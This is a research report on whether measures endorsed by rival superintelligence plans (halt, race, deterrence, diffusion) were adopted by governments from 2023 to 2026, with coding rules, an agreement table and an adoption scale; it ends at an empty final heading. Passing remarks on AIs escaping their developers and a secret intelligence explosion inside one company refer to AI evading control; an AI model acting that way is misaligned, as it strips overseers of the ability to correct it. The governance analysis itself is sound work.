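# Did governments adopt the measures that rival AI plans agreed on? The record from 2023 to 2026

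## Rival AI plans and why their overlap might predict policy

Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China have written their first rules for advanced AI. In that time, researchers, campaigners and former employees of AI companies have published plans for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In this report, a plan is a published, end-to-end proposal for how governments and companies should handle its arrival.

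Rival AI plans differ on whether anyone should build superintelligence, which country should get there first, and whether the word even describes something coherent. Many still recommend some of the same near-term government measures, such as public bodies that test new models and rules requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk. A measure counts as shared here when plans from at least three of the four camps below endorse it and no plan opposes it. This report examines whether such agreement predicted what governments did between 2023 and December 2026. If it did, advocates may gain more from a joint statement with their rivals than from winning arguments against them. If it did not, joint statements are mostly irrelevant to policy.

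### The four camps

People in the halt camp fear that nobody can control a system much more intelligent than its makers, and that building one could end in human extinction. They want governments to stop or delay the development of such systems. Their representative plan is *A Narrow Path*, which staff at the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024. The plan combines national laws with new international institutions and aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years.

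The race camp has the opposite worry about time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would decide any military contest. He fears a Chinese victory, but also a close race in which neither side dares to pause for safety, so he wants the United States and its allies far enough ahead to use part of their lead for caution. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Lawfare, a site for legal and security analysis, noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis.

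The deterrence camp considers it dangerous for any state to win the race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence threatens every other state's survival, whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project, by cyberattack or in the extreme by striking its data centres, and fear of sabotage should keep every state from seeking a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends tight control of chips and model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) to keep both from terrorists, and investment in domestic chip manufacturing.

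Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the diffusion camp's view in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and worry more about inequality, concentrated power and misuse by people than about AI rebelling. They want governments to help AI spread and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm. Their position has since shifted slightly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

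This last camp's proposals only loosely count as a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they say they are not attempting a comprehensive governance framework. This report includes them because they most often object to what the others want, so leaving them out would make agreement much easier to find. A reader could reasonably choose to exclude them.

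The camps do disagree, and Hendrycks and colleagues devote a section to the flaws of three rival strategies. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and they think a state-run crash project would invite attack. The third strategy is a hands-off approach with no export controls and free release of model weights. The diffusion camp takes a similar position on those two points, though Narayanan and Kapoor favour a good deal of regulation that a hands-off advocate would reject.

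### Why agreement might predict adoption

Officials have to act before anyone knows which forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromising between worldviews is unlikely to work, because a policy that guards against one future can worsen another. Nonproliferation, for example, aims to keep powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences or bans on openly released models. This might contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the policy concentrates the market and leaves society dependent on a few points of failure. By contrast, they list transparency among "no regret" policies, which help whatever happens.

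A minister can support a measure without settling the argument about timelines if the measure helps whether or not superintelligence arrives soon. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives soon, *a* the value of the measure if it does, and *b* the value if it does not. The expected value is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is positive for every *p* when *a* and *b* are both positive. By contrast, suppose a licensing scheme is worth 10 if superintelligence is near and −5 if it is not (numbers invented for illustration). Its expected value is positive only when *p* exceeds one third, and somebody has to defend that estimate in public. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can, because they see no class of past events and no reliable model from which to derive it.

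The weak point is *b*. A reporting duty takes staff time and may expose trade secrets, so a minister who hears mostly from the companies that would have to report may well put its value below zero.

Agreement should also reduce opposition. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the formation of an organised sceptical camp to the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting themselves, but others were scholars and advocates of progress who thought the state was overstepping, because the case for the bill rested on premises about AI risk that they did not accept. These scholars and advocates have less reason to organise against a measure that does not depend on such premises.

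A measure that rival plans share also has more people pushing for it. The clearest case comes from 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, met with several members of the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which superintelligence leads within a few years to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The two sides' joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, endorses mandatory transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers, and more technical expertise inside government. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

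That is good evidence that people with clashing forecasts can want the same law. It is weaker evidence that all four camps agree, since nobody involved was arguing for a race or for deterrence by sabotage. The agreement also covers only the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI able to match top humans at virtually everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the decade, and *AI 2027* considers that arrival more likely than not. The essay leaves open the details that legislators fight over, such as which companies a duty covers, what counts as an audit, and how large the fine is.

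Researchers at RAND, a think tank with long ties to the US military, have reasoned similarly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prioritise measures that avert strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised debates into concrete strategies. So common ground appeals to people beyond those who wrote the plans, including researchers whom defence officials already consult.

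### Why it might not

About ten people wrote the four representative plans, all of them in English and most of them in the United States or Britain. Several of these people worked on more than one document. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the main diffusion plan, helped write the common-ground essay and then revised their own position. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, also co-wrote a July 2026 plan for slowing down with four others, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe that plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. When so few people agree, it may be because they attended the same workshop, and legislatures may never notice their agreement.

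Some of these plans get noticed. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for designing policies against superintelligence and then taking them to every relevant person in the democratic process. But access does not guarantee influence, because a policymaker can read a plan and still oppose all of its goals.

Governments answer to people other than plan authors. Voters who are angry about deepfakes, or about chatbots that befriend children, can get a law passed without any plan author taking part. Companies can slow a measure that every camp supports. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that even for transparency, officials must balance industry against outside interests, and they treat that contest as mostly separate from the dispute over worldviews. Security agencies have their own reasons for wanting a rival state to have fewer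 chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by Washington and Beijing but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The timing of the plans is also a problem. All four representative plans appeared after President Biden signed a long executive order on AI in October 2023 and Britain announced its AI Safety Institute a few days later. Writers who endorsed testing bodies in 2024 or 2025 may have been approving what governments were already doing. If so, the plans agree because the measures had already been adopted, and their overlap doesn't predict policy.

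The rival explanations predict different outcomes for some measures. Narayanan and Kapoor reject export controls on AI hardware, while Hendrycks and colleagues build much of their strategy on them. The common-ground essay includes independent audits, but these are of little use to a defence ministry. If governments kept tightening chip controls and left audits voluntary, the interests of security agencies would explain the record better than agreement among authors. The reverse pattern would favour agreement as the explanation.

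### Legal routes, and how easily each one comes undone

How a government adopts a measure matters almost as much as whether it does, because one person can quickly cancel rules made in some ways. The adoption scale therefore ranks a statute above action taken on executive authority alone.

| Route | Who makes it | What undoing it takes | How easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order | The president | A signature from that president or the next | Very easy |
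| US agency rule | A federal department, under powers from Congress | Usually a new rule, with public comment and reasons that courts can review | Moderate; easy for export controls |
| US statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, usually with 60 of 100 senators willing to end debate | Another statute | Hard |
| Provision in a must-pass bill | Congress, inside a bill it cannot afford to drop | Another statute, perhaps next year's version of the same bill | Hard |
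| US state law | A state legislature and governor | Repeal, a federal law that overrides it, or a court ruling | Moderate |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the member states' governments, on a proposal from the European Commission | An amending regulation through the same bodies | Hard to repeal, easier to delay |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with input from companies; the Commission approves it | A revision; companies may also decline to sign | Easy |
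| Chinese administrative measures | The Cyberspace Administration of China, often with other ministries | New measures from the same bodies | Easy in law |
| Chinese technical standards | Standards committees under state supervision | A revised standard | Easy in law |

An executive order directs federal agencies and must rest on powers the president already holds, so it can do little to private companies unless an existing statute supports it. Agency rules apply directly to companies. Removing one normally takes months, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedure. The Commerce Department used that exemption in May 2025, when it announced the end of a worldwide chip-export rule two days before companies had to comply.

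The must-pass bill that matters most for AI is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and has passed Congress every year for more than six decades. Legislators attach measures to it that would never get floor time alone. Measures that stay in the bill become law, but negotiators from the two chambers settle the final text largely in private and drop many that either side dislikes.

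Congress can override state laws through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A president cannot do this by executive order alone, though the administration can sue states or threaten their federal funding.

US courts could also strike down a measure, even one passed by Congress. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law expose proposals for AI model licences and government classification of AI research to legal challenge. The rival plans also don't fully agree on licensing, since Narayanan and Kapoor count it among the nonproliferation measures they oppose.

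The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member state without any national law to put it into effect. Its code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it gains a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can therefore use the code to change much of what companies do without amending the Act.

The Chinese rules in the table are formally easy to reverse, but that is a poor guide to how long they will last. Ministries issue administrative measures without a vote in the National People's Congress and often label them "interim". Many technical standards are only recommendations on paper, but they bind in practice when regulators check a company's model against them before allowing its release. No opposition party is in a position to win office and revoke these rules, and companies have little prospect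 of overturning a ministry's rule in court.

### Dates, 2023 to 2026

- 15 August 2023: China's interim measures for generative AI services take effect.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 2 November 2023: Britain announces its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.
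- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
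- 13 January 2026: The US Commerce Department opens case-by-case licensing for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
- July 2026: Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors publish *AI 2040: Plan A*.
- 10 November 2026: Kapoor and colleagues publish their revised diffusion position.

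## How to decide which measures the plans share

Rival plans can seem to agree on everything or on very little, depending on which plans someone picks, how broadly they word the measures and how generously they read vague passages. Settling those choices in advance takes four steps: choosing the plans, writing every measure at the same level of detail, coding each plan, and having a second person repeat the coding.

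### Choosing the plans

A plan must be end-to-end, come from people outside government, and name things governments should do. If a camp has several such plans, it is better to code at least two, so that one author's quirks aren't taken for the whole camp's view. Each camp counts only once toward a measure, however many of its plans endorse it.

Three of the plans come from the halt camp. *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) would require licences for large training runs. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the arithmetic operations that go into training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A new run the size of the one behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal. Governments would also locate the world's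 AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

The third halt plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026. The team behind *AI 2027* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, in the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move those to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human experts.

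Plan A belongs in the halt camp because its purpose is delay, but the fit is imperfect. Plan A rejects a complete stop, which it calls Plan S. It says that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" (quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*). It also calls for AI to spread widely, which is a diffusion aim.

A fourth halt plan, Keep the Future Human (2025), proposes chips that run only while an authority keeps renewing their licence. The coding excludes it because it would mostly add endorsements of measures that another halt plan already endorses.

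The race camp is harder to represent because its only full plan is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which includes a chapter on securing AI companies against Chinese espionage. Two shorter documents could be added, though neither is an end-to-end plan. The first is *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Scher and colleagues list among proposals to "race ahead while slowing opponents". The second is a 2025 list of recommendations for American AI leadership from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It covers government evaluation of American and foreign models, better enforcement of export controls, and support for American open-source AI. A strict coder would drop both documents, leaving one author's work to represent the camp.

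The other two camps have one plan each, *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) for deterrence and *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) for diffusion. Other statements by their authors, or by organisations the authors work with, help to settle unclear cases.

The plans could also be divided into more than four camps. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) at RAND use six archetypal strategies and look for steps that make sense as a foundation for any of them. With six groups, a rule of "three camps out of four" would have to change, and so would the results for some measures, probably.

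### Why the White House's plan stays out

The most obvious candidate for the race column is the US government's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, written by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. In the text that CNAS (2025) reproduces, they describe its contents as policy goals for near-term execution by the federal government. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the plan's main items are still proposals, limited to what federal agencies can do.

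The Action Plan is excluded because it is part of the outcome, not because of its quality. An official proposal already scores 1 on the adoption scale, so the government whose behaviour the exercise is meant to predict has begun to adopt every measure in the Action Plan. For example, the Action Plan recommends stepping up enforcement of chip export controls and closing loopholes in them, which LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed. If officials write that down in July and do it the next spring, they have carried out their own decision, and coding the document as a plan would count this as a successful prediction.

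Counting a government's own plan among the rival plans can make agreement seem to predict adoption much better than it does. Suppose halt and diffusion plans endorse the same ten measures and race plans endorse none of them. The government lists five of the ten in its own plan and carries out four of those, plus one of the other five. Agreement among the outside plans can't predict which measures the government adopts, because the same two camps endorse all ten. But if we count the government's plan as a race plan, five measures have the support of three camps, and the government adopted 80% of those and 20% of the rest.

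Excluding the Action Plan does not make the remaining plans fully independent of the administration. IFP wrote its list as a submission to the Action Plan consultation. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the centre Hendrycks founded, also submitted a response, which was based on the three pillars of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Outsiders wrote both submissions, so both can count as evidence of what outsiders wanted. But people who write to an administration tend to ask for things it might grant, so IFP's list deserves less weight than a book written for the general public.

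### Writing measures at one level of detail

All four camps recommend "transparency", but the word covers different measures. Hendrycks and colleagues mean that rival states can see into each other's data centres. Scher and colleagues would begin their staged path to a treaty with transparency between governments. Plan A has a principle called Total Research Transparency, under which AI companies publish their training algorithms and open their research to outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and Amodei wants transparency legislation.

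Fewer plans share a measure as its wording becomes more specific. If the measure is "the law requires frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks", the deterrence camp no longer shares it, because inspecting a rival's data centre has nothing to do with what a company tells the public. If it is "independent auditors must examine frontier models", the race camp doesn't share it either. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes Amodei's view that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", with more binding rules to follow once there is evidence to support them. No plan endorses exactly "mandatory outside audits above a compute threshold". The closest is the MIRI treaty, which has government inspectors monitoring training above 10^22 FLOP, but it would ban outright the frontier models that an audit law would cover.

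Everybody also favours security, and most of the plans that discuss it would have companies guard model weights against theft. But the race and halt camps disagree about algorithms. Aschenbrenner wants companies to keep their algorithmic secrets from China, while Plan A would have companies publish them.

Anyone can make the plans seem to agree by describing their measures more generally, or to disagree by describing them in more detail, so the level of detail should be fixed before coding begins. Here, each measure must name who has to act, what they have to do, and who receives the result or benefits from it, and must leave out thresholds, fines and the name of the agency. "Developers publish how they manage serious risks" passes. "Transparency" fails because it names nobody, and "audits above 10^26 FLOP" fails because it includes a number. This level of detail is somewhat arbitrary, but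 it is about that of a bill's title, which makes the measures easier to compare with what governments did.

### Coding each plan

A plan counts as endorsing a measure if it recommends that governments adopt it, and as opposing a measure if it rejects the measure or a class that plainly includes it. A plan that does neither counts as silent. The Knight Institute essay rejects nonproliferation, for instance, so it counts as opposing export controls, licensing and bans on open-weight models.

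Silence is the hardest code to justify, because it takes a close reading of every chapter and appendix. The table below therefore uses a dash where it records no position. A dash leaves open whether the plan is silent on the measure. A topic heading doesn't count as a position. In Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, the director of ControlAI spends several minutes on cybersecurity at AI companies, but a coder can't tell from that alone which law he wants.

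Endorsing a stronger measure counts as endorsing a weaker one only if the stronger measure includes the weaker one. For example, a plan that requires government approval of training runs also endorses reporting them to the government, because the government can't approve a run it doesn't know about. Such a plan does not count as endorsing publication, since the approval process can be secret. Each code describes the plan as published, and any later change of position goes in a note.

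Sometimes the people behind a plan answer a question in another document. For Plan A, one such document is *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh from late 2025 that most staff of the group behind the plan tentatively agreed with. Marsh is confident about only two recommendations. The first is a joint select committee of Congress on AGI. The second is chip policy, meaning a registry of AI chips and a ready-made way to refit data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. He also wants more technical talent in government. He is unsure about export controls, and even about protecting data centres against foreign states, because weak security works a little like transparency and strong security could make it easier for a company to hide rapid progress. The table puts endorsements from companion documents in brackets.

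### The joint statement

The most useful companion document is the essay that the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors published together in Asterisk on 12 November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft from his conversations with the others at conferences and workshops. The others then rewrote it several times until each was satisfied with it. Two months earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had included a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views. The joint essay doesn't really contradict that, because its policy points don't require anyone to move towards the other side's forecast.

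The first five of the Asterisk article's eleven points are mostly forecasts, and the rest concern alignment and policy. The article calls for legally required disclosure, stronger whistleblower protection, and detailed reports from developers on why they believe their systems are safe. It also calls for auditors to evaluate models during training as well as at the end, and for safe harbours that would give outside researchers legal cover to test models without a company's permission. Governments should help evaluate models, especially where national security is involved, and watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research inside one company without outsiders knowing. The article also says that current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

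The statement is limited as evidence because the group would have dropped any point that one author could not accept, so it doesn't show where they disagreed. It does not mention export controls, licensing or open-weight models, the subjects on which Narayanan and Kapoor had objected most clearly seven months earlier.

The joint statement is also not independent of the plans. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Plan A's authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, and Larsen, Lifland and Kokotajlo had signed the joint statement. Coding the statement as a ninth plan would count those three people twice, so it appears in the table only as bracketed endorsements for Plan A and *AI as Normal Technology*.

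### Checking the codes with a second coder

A second person should code the same plans by the same rules without seeing the first person's codes. Ideally, the second person also wouldn't know which measures became law, because someone who knows that a bill passed will tend to read support for it into a vague paragraph.

The usual score for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for the amount that luck would produce:

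κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each judge 20 cells, give the same code in 16, and each mark ten cells "endorses" and ten "silent". Observed agreement is 16/20 = 0.8. If they coded at random in those proportions, they would both choose "endorses" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both choose "silent" with the same probability, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is the top of the "moderate" range by one common rule of thumb. That is high enough to proceed, but the four disputed cells need a third opinion, and the published kappa should be the one calculated before the coders resolved their disagreements.

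Correcting for chance matters a lot because most plans don't mention most measures. If each coder marks 18 of 20 cells "silent" and two "endorses", chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the coders match on 18 cells, their raw agreement is 90%, but their chance-corrected score is only 0.44.

Only one person coded the table, so it has no kappa score for agreement between coders. A second coder would most likely dispute a handful of cells. Narayanan and Kapoor call surveillance of data centres increasingly impractical as training gets cheaper, which could count as opposing a chip register, though they never mention one. IFP's support for open-source AI is in tension with restricting open weights, but IFP does not reject the idea. Plan A's security measures are meant as much to stop AIs from escaping as to prevent theft.

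### The table

E means the plan endorses the measure, and (E) means its authors or their organisation endorses it in another document. W means the plan uses the same word for a different measure. U means the authors are undecided, and O means the plan opposes the measure. A dash means no position.

| Measure | Halt: *A Narrow Path*, Oct 2024 | Halt: MIRI treaty, Nov 2025 | Halt: Plan A, Jul 2026 | Race: *Situational Awareness*, Jun 2024 | Race: IFP list, 2025 | Race: Amodei's essays, 2024 and 2026 | Deterrence: *Superintelligence Strategy*, Mar 2025 | Diffusion: *AI as Normal Technology*, Apr 2025 | Camps for / against |
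| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers publish how they manage serious risks | – | W | E | – | – | E | W | E | 3 / 0 |
| Developers protect model weights from theft | – | – | E | E | – | – | E | – | 3 / 0 |
| Government builds the expertise to test frontier models | – | – | (E) | – | E | – | – | (E) | 3 / 0 |
| The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies | – | W | (E) | – | – | – | (E) | E | 3 / 0 |
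| Independent auditors examine frontier models | – | – | (E) | – | – | – | – | (E) | 2 / 0 |
| Outside researchers get legal safe harbours | – | – | (E) | – | – | – | – | E | 2 / 0 |
| Developers report serious incidents | – | – | (E) | – | – | – | – | E | 2 / 0 |
| Government keeps a register of AI chips | – | E | E | – | – | – | E | – | 2 / 0 |
| Developers report large training runs to government | E | E | E | – | – | – | – | – | 1 / 0 |
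| Chip sellers need permission to export | – | E | U | – | E | E | E | O | 3 / 1 |
| Government approves large training runs in advance | E | E | E | – | – | – | – | O | 1 / 1 |
| Government restricts open release of frontier weights | – | – | E | – | – | – | E | O | 2 / 1 |

Four measures have three camps in favour and no plan against, but only the first two meet this test on the plans' own text. The other two, government testing and whistleblower protection, qualify only if the bracketed codes are counted. The looser count is better for testing whether agreement predicts adoption because it gives the best chance of finding a link.

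Even the two stronger results depend on a few cells. The halt camp's support for both measures rests on Plan A, which appeared in July 2026, after much of the policy it might be supposed to predict. If only the four representative plans are counted, no measure has support from three camps, though *A Narrow Path* may endorse some of the measures marked with a dash under its name. The race camp's only endorsement of disclosure comes from Amodei, whose company has to obey disclosure laws, so it could reflect industry acceptance as easily as agreement between worldviews.

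The plans that mention whistleblowers don't all propose the same policy. The CAIS Action Fund and the diffusion paper call for laws that protect employees who speak up. In the MIRI treaty, whistleblower programmes help governments catch people doing banned research. The laws might look similar at first, but they would be meant to expose quite different conduct.

Export controls are the hardest measure to classify as shared or not. Three camps endorse them, more than endorse audits or a chip register, but for different reasons. Race plans aim them at China. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly stress keeping chips from terrorists and smugglers. Scher and colleagues would have China help enforce them against countries that stay outside the treaty. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's wish list as including "enforcing or repealing export controls", which doesn't clearly favour them.

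Chip export controls fail the test because of a single O, for the diffusion camp's plan, and that camp's position has since softened. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the controls "a modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, while still doubting that they keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for more than a few months. That reads as undecided, and coding the camp by this position instead of its plan would make export controls a shared measure. The table keeps the O because the rule was to code plans as published, but any conclusion about agreement and adoption should be checked under both codings.

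## How to decide whether a measure was adopted

Testing whether agreement among plans predicts policy requires a second list, of what governments did. That list needs more than a yes or no beside each shared measure, because governments have acted on AI through many kinds of document with different legal force. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) examines five early attempts to regulate AI: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, Canada's AI and Data Act, China's interim measures for generative AI and a Brazilian bill. At the end of 2024, only the EU's was a statute. The American order and the Chinese measures were in force on executive authority, and the Canadian and Brazilian texts were still bills. Within three weeks, President Trump had revoked the order and the Canadian bill had died with the parliamentary session.

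### The scale and the scoring dates

The adoption scale has four steps, which mainly reflect how hard a measure is to undo.

| Score | Meaning | What earns it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No official action | Nothing official, or only a bill from a single legislator |
| 1 | Only proposed, or voluntary | A government proposal; a bill that a committee or chamber has backed; an official scheme that companies may decline to join |
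| 2 | In force on executive authority | A US executive order or agency rule; Chinese administrative measures; a body that ministers set up and fund |
| 3 | Enacted in statute | An act of Congress; a US state law; an EU regulation |

Some cases fall between two scores. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a bill scores 1 only once a government, a committee or a whole chamber has backed it, and it returns to 0 if it fails. A testing institute that ministers create and fund scores 2 even if companies cooperate voluntarily, because the measure only requires the government to build expertise. The EU's code of practice would score 1 by itself, but a duty in the AI Act that the code only explains scores 3. A Chinese standard that is formally a recommendation scores 1, or 2 if regulators check models against it before release.

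The scores rank measures from least to most secure, but the step from 2 to 3 needn't equal the step from 0 to 1, so an average of several scores means little. The ranking also fits some countries better than others. For example, a Chinese ministry's rule and a US executive order both score 2, but the Chinese rule is likely to last longer. Comparing one country's scores over time is therefore safer than comparing two countries.

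Each measure gets a score for 31 December 2024, 31 December 2025 and 5 December 2026. The earliest date comes before the deterrence and diffusion plans, so a high score on that date cannot be the result of agreement among all four camps. It also comes just before Trump took office. By the end of 2025 the four representative plans were all public, and the new administration had had almost a year to keep or cancel what it inherited. The last date is the most recent, but a measure in this year's defence authorisation bill may score 1 on 5 December and 3 by New Year, because presidents signed the last three of these acts between 18 and 23 December.

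Checking a measure's status on only one date can be misleading. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents to find subjects the two countries might discuss. They finished the analysis before Trump revoked Biden's order, a significant part of their American evidence, and had to add a note about the revocation.

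### When and where a measure counts

Researchers who track climate law don't agree on when a law starts to count. *Climate Policy Ambition* (Schaub, Tosun and colleagues, 2022) compared three databases. One gives the date of adoption, another gives the year a policy entered into force, and only the Climate Policy Database also has the date a policy ended. Counting from signature captures the political decision, which agreement between plans should influence if it influences anything. Counting from entry into force captures when companies have to act, and leaves out rules that governments abandon before then.

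On the adoption scale, a statute scores 3 from signature, because stopping it takes another statute. An executive measure scores 2 only once it is in force, because officials can easily withdraw it before then, as the Commerce Department did with its worldwide chip-export rule. This rule favors statutes. California's SB 53 was signed three months before it took effect on 1 January 2026, so the state scores 3 on 31 December 2025, when the law was not yet in force. If the effective date appears beside each score, readers who prefer to count from entry into force can lower the score themselves.

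Counting every country that has a rule on model evaluation would overstate adoption, because almost none of them requires developers to evaluate their models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no leading AI developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU put a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

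Since a few companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, one law in either country may matter more than twenty elsewhere. But adoption by one enthusiastic government is weak evidence that agreement between rival plans generally leads to adoption. Adoption by twenty governments doesn't provide twenty independent tests either, because governments copy each other. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state laws. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictors of whether a state would adopt a law were adoption by nearby states and by states with similar voter preferences. Since 2000, the best predictor has been party alignment.

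This report scores the US federal government, the US states, the EU, Britain and China separately and gives no total. The entry for the states names the state that went furthest. Separate scores are harder to summarise, but a total would hide cases in which the federal government did nothing and California passed a law.

### Weak, diluted and renamed measures

A government can pass a law without giving it staff, a budget or penalties. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) separates the number of policy instruments from their intensity, which includes budget and implementation. By that standard, many AI measures have low intensity. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

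A law does not lose a point for going unenforced. Most AI laws are too new for anyone to judge their enforcement, and an absence of fines may only mean that companies are complying. The text beside the score should give the enforcer, the funding and the penalty where these are known. The drawback is that a symbolic statute scores higher than a well-funded programme that a minister runs.

Diluted measures cause more disagreement. Suppose plans demand that independent auditors examine frontier models, and a legislature instead requires companies to publish a description of their own tests. Each measure is defined by the action it requires, so audits score 0 and publication scores 3. Scoring them separately avoids overstating the plans' success while still recording a binding law on the same concern. If the legislature had kept the audits but made them voluntary, audits would score 1.

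If a government keeps audits mandatory but exempts all but the largest companies, audits score 3, because the definition does not include thresholds. This is probably the easiest result to dispute, since a high enough threshold can exempt every company.

Other researchers measure a rule's content in more detail. Radaelli and Rangoni (2025), in *Regulation and its metrics*, describe one approach that rates a rule's obligation (how binding it is), precision (how exact it is) and delegation (how far a third party can interpret or enforce it). They apply it to the rules for credit rating agencies, which went from a voluntary international code in 2004 to an EU regulation with compulsory licences and sanctions in 2009. On the adoption scale, that is a move from 1 to 3. The scale reflects the change in obligation well, but a vague regulation without licences would also score 3.

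A measure that comes back under another name is still the same measure if the same people must do the same thing for the same recipients, even though the later government made its own decision to adopt it. The American AI safety institute, which was renamed in 2025, may be an example. If the duties have shrunk, it is a diluted version. A measure that survives a change of government under a new name is, if anything, better evidence of broad support than one that no opponent has had the chance to cancel.

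### A made-up measure, scored three times

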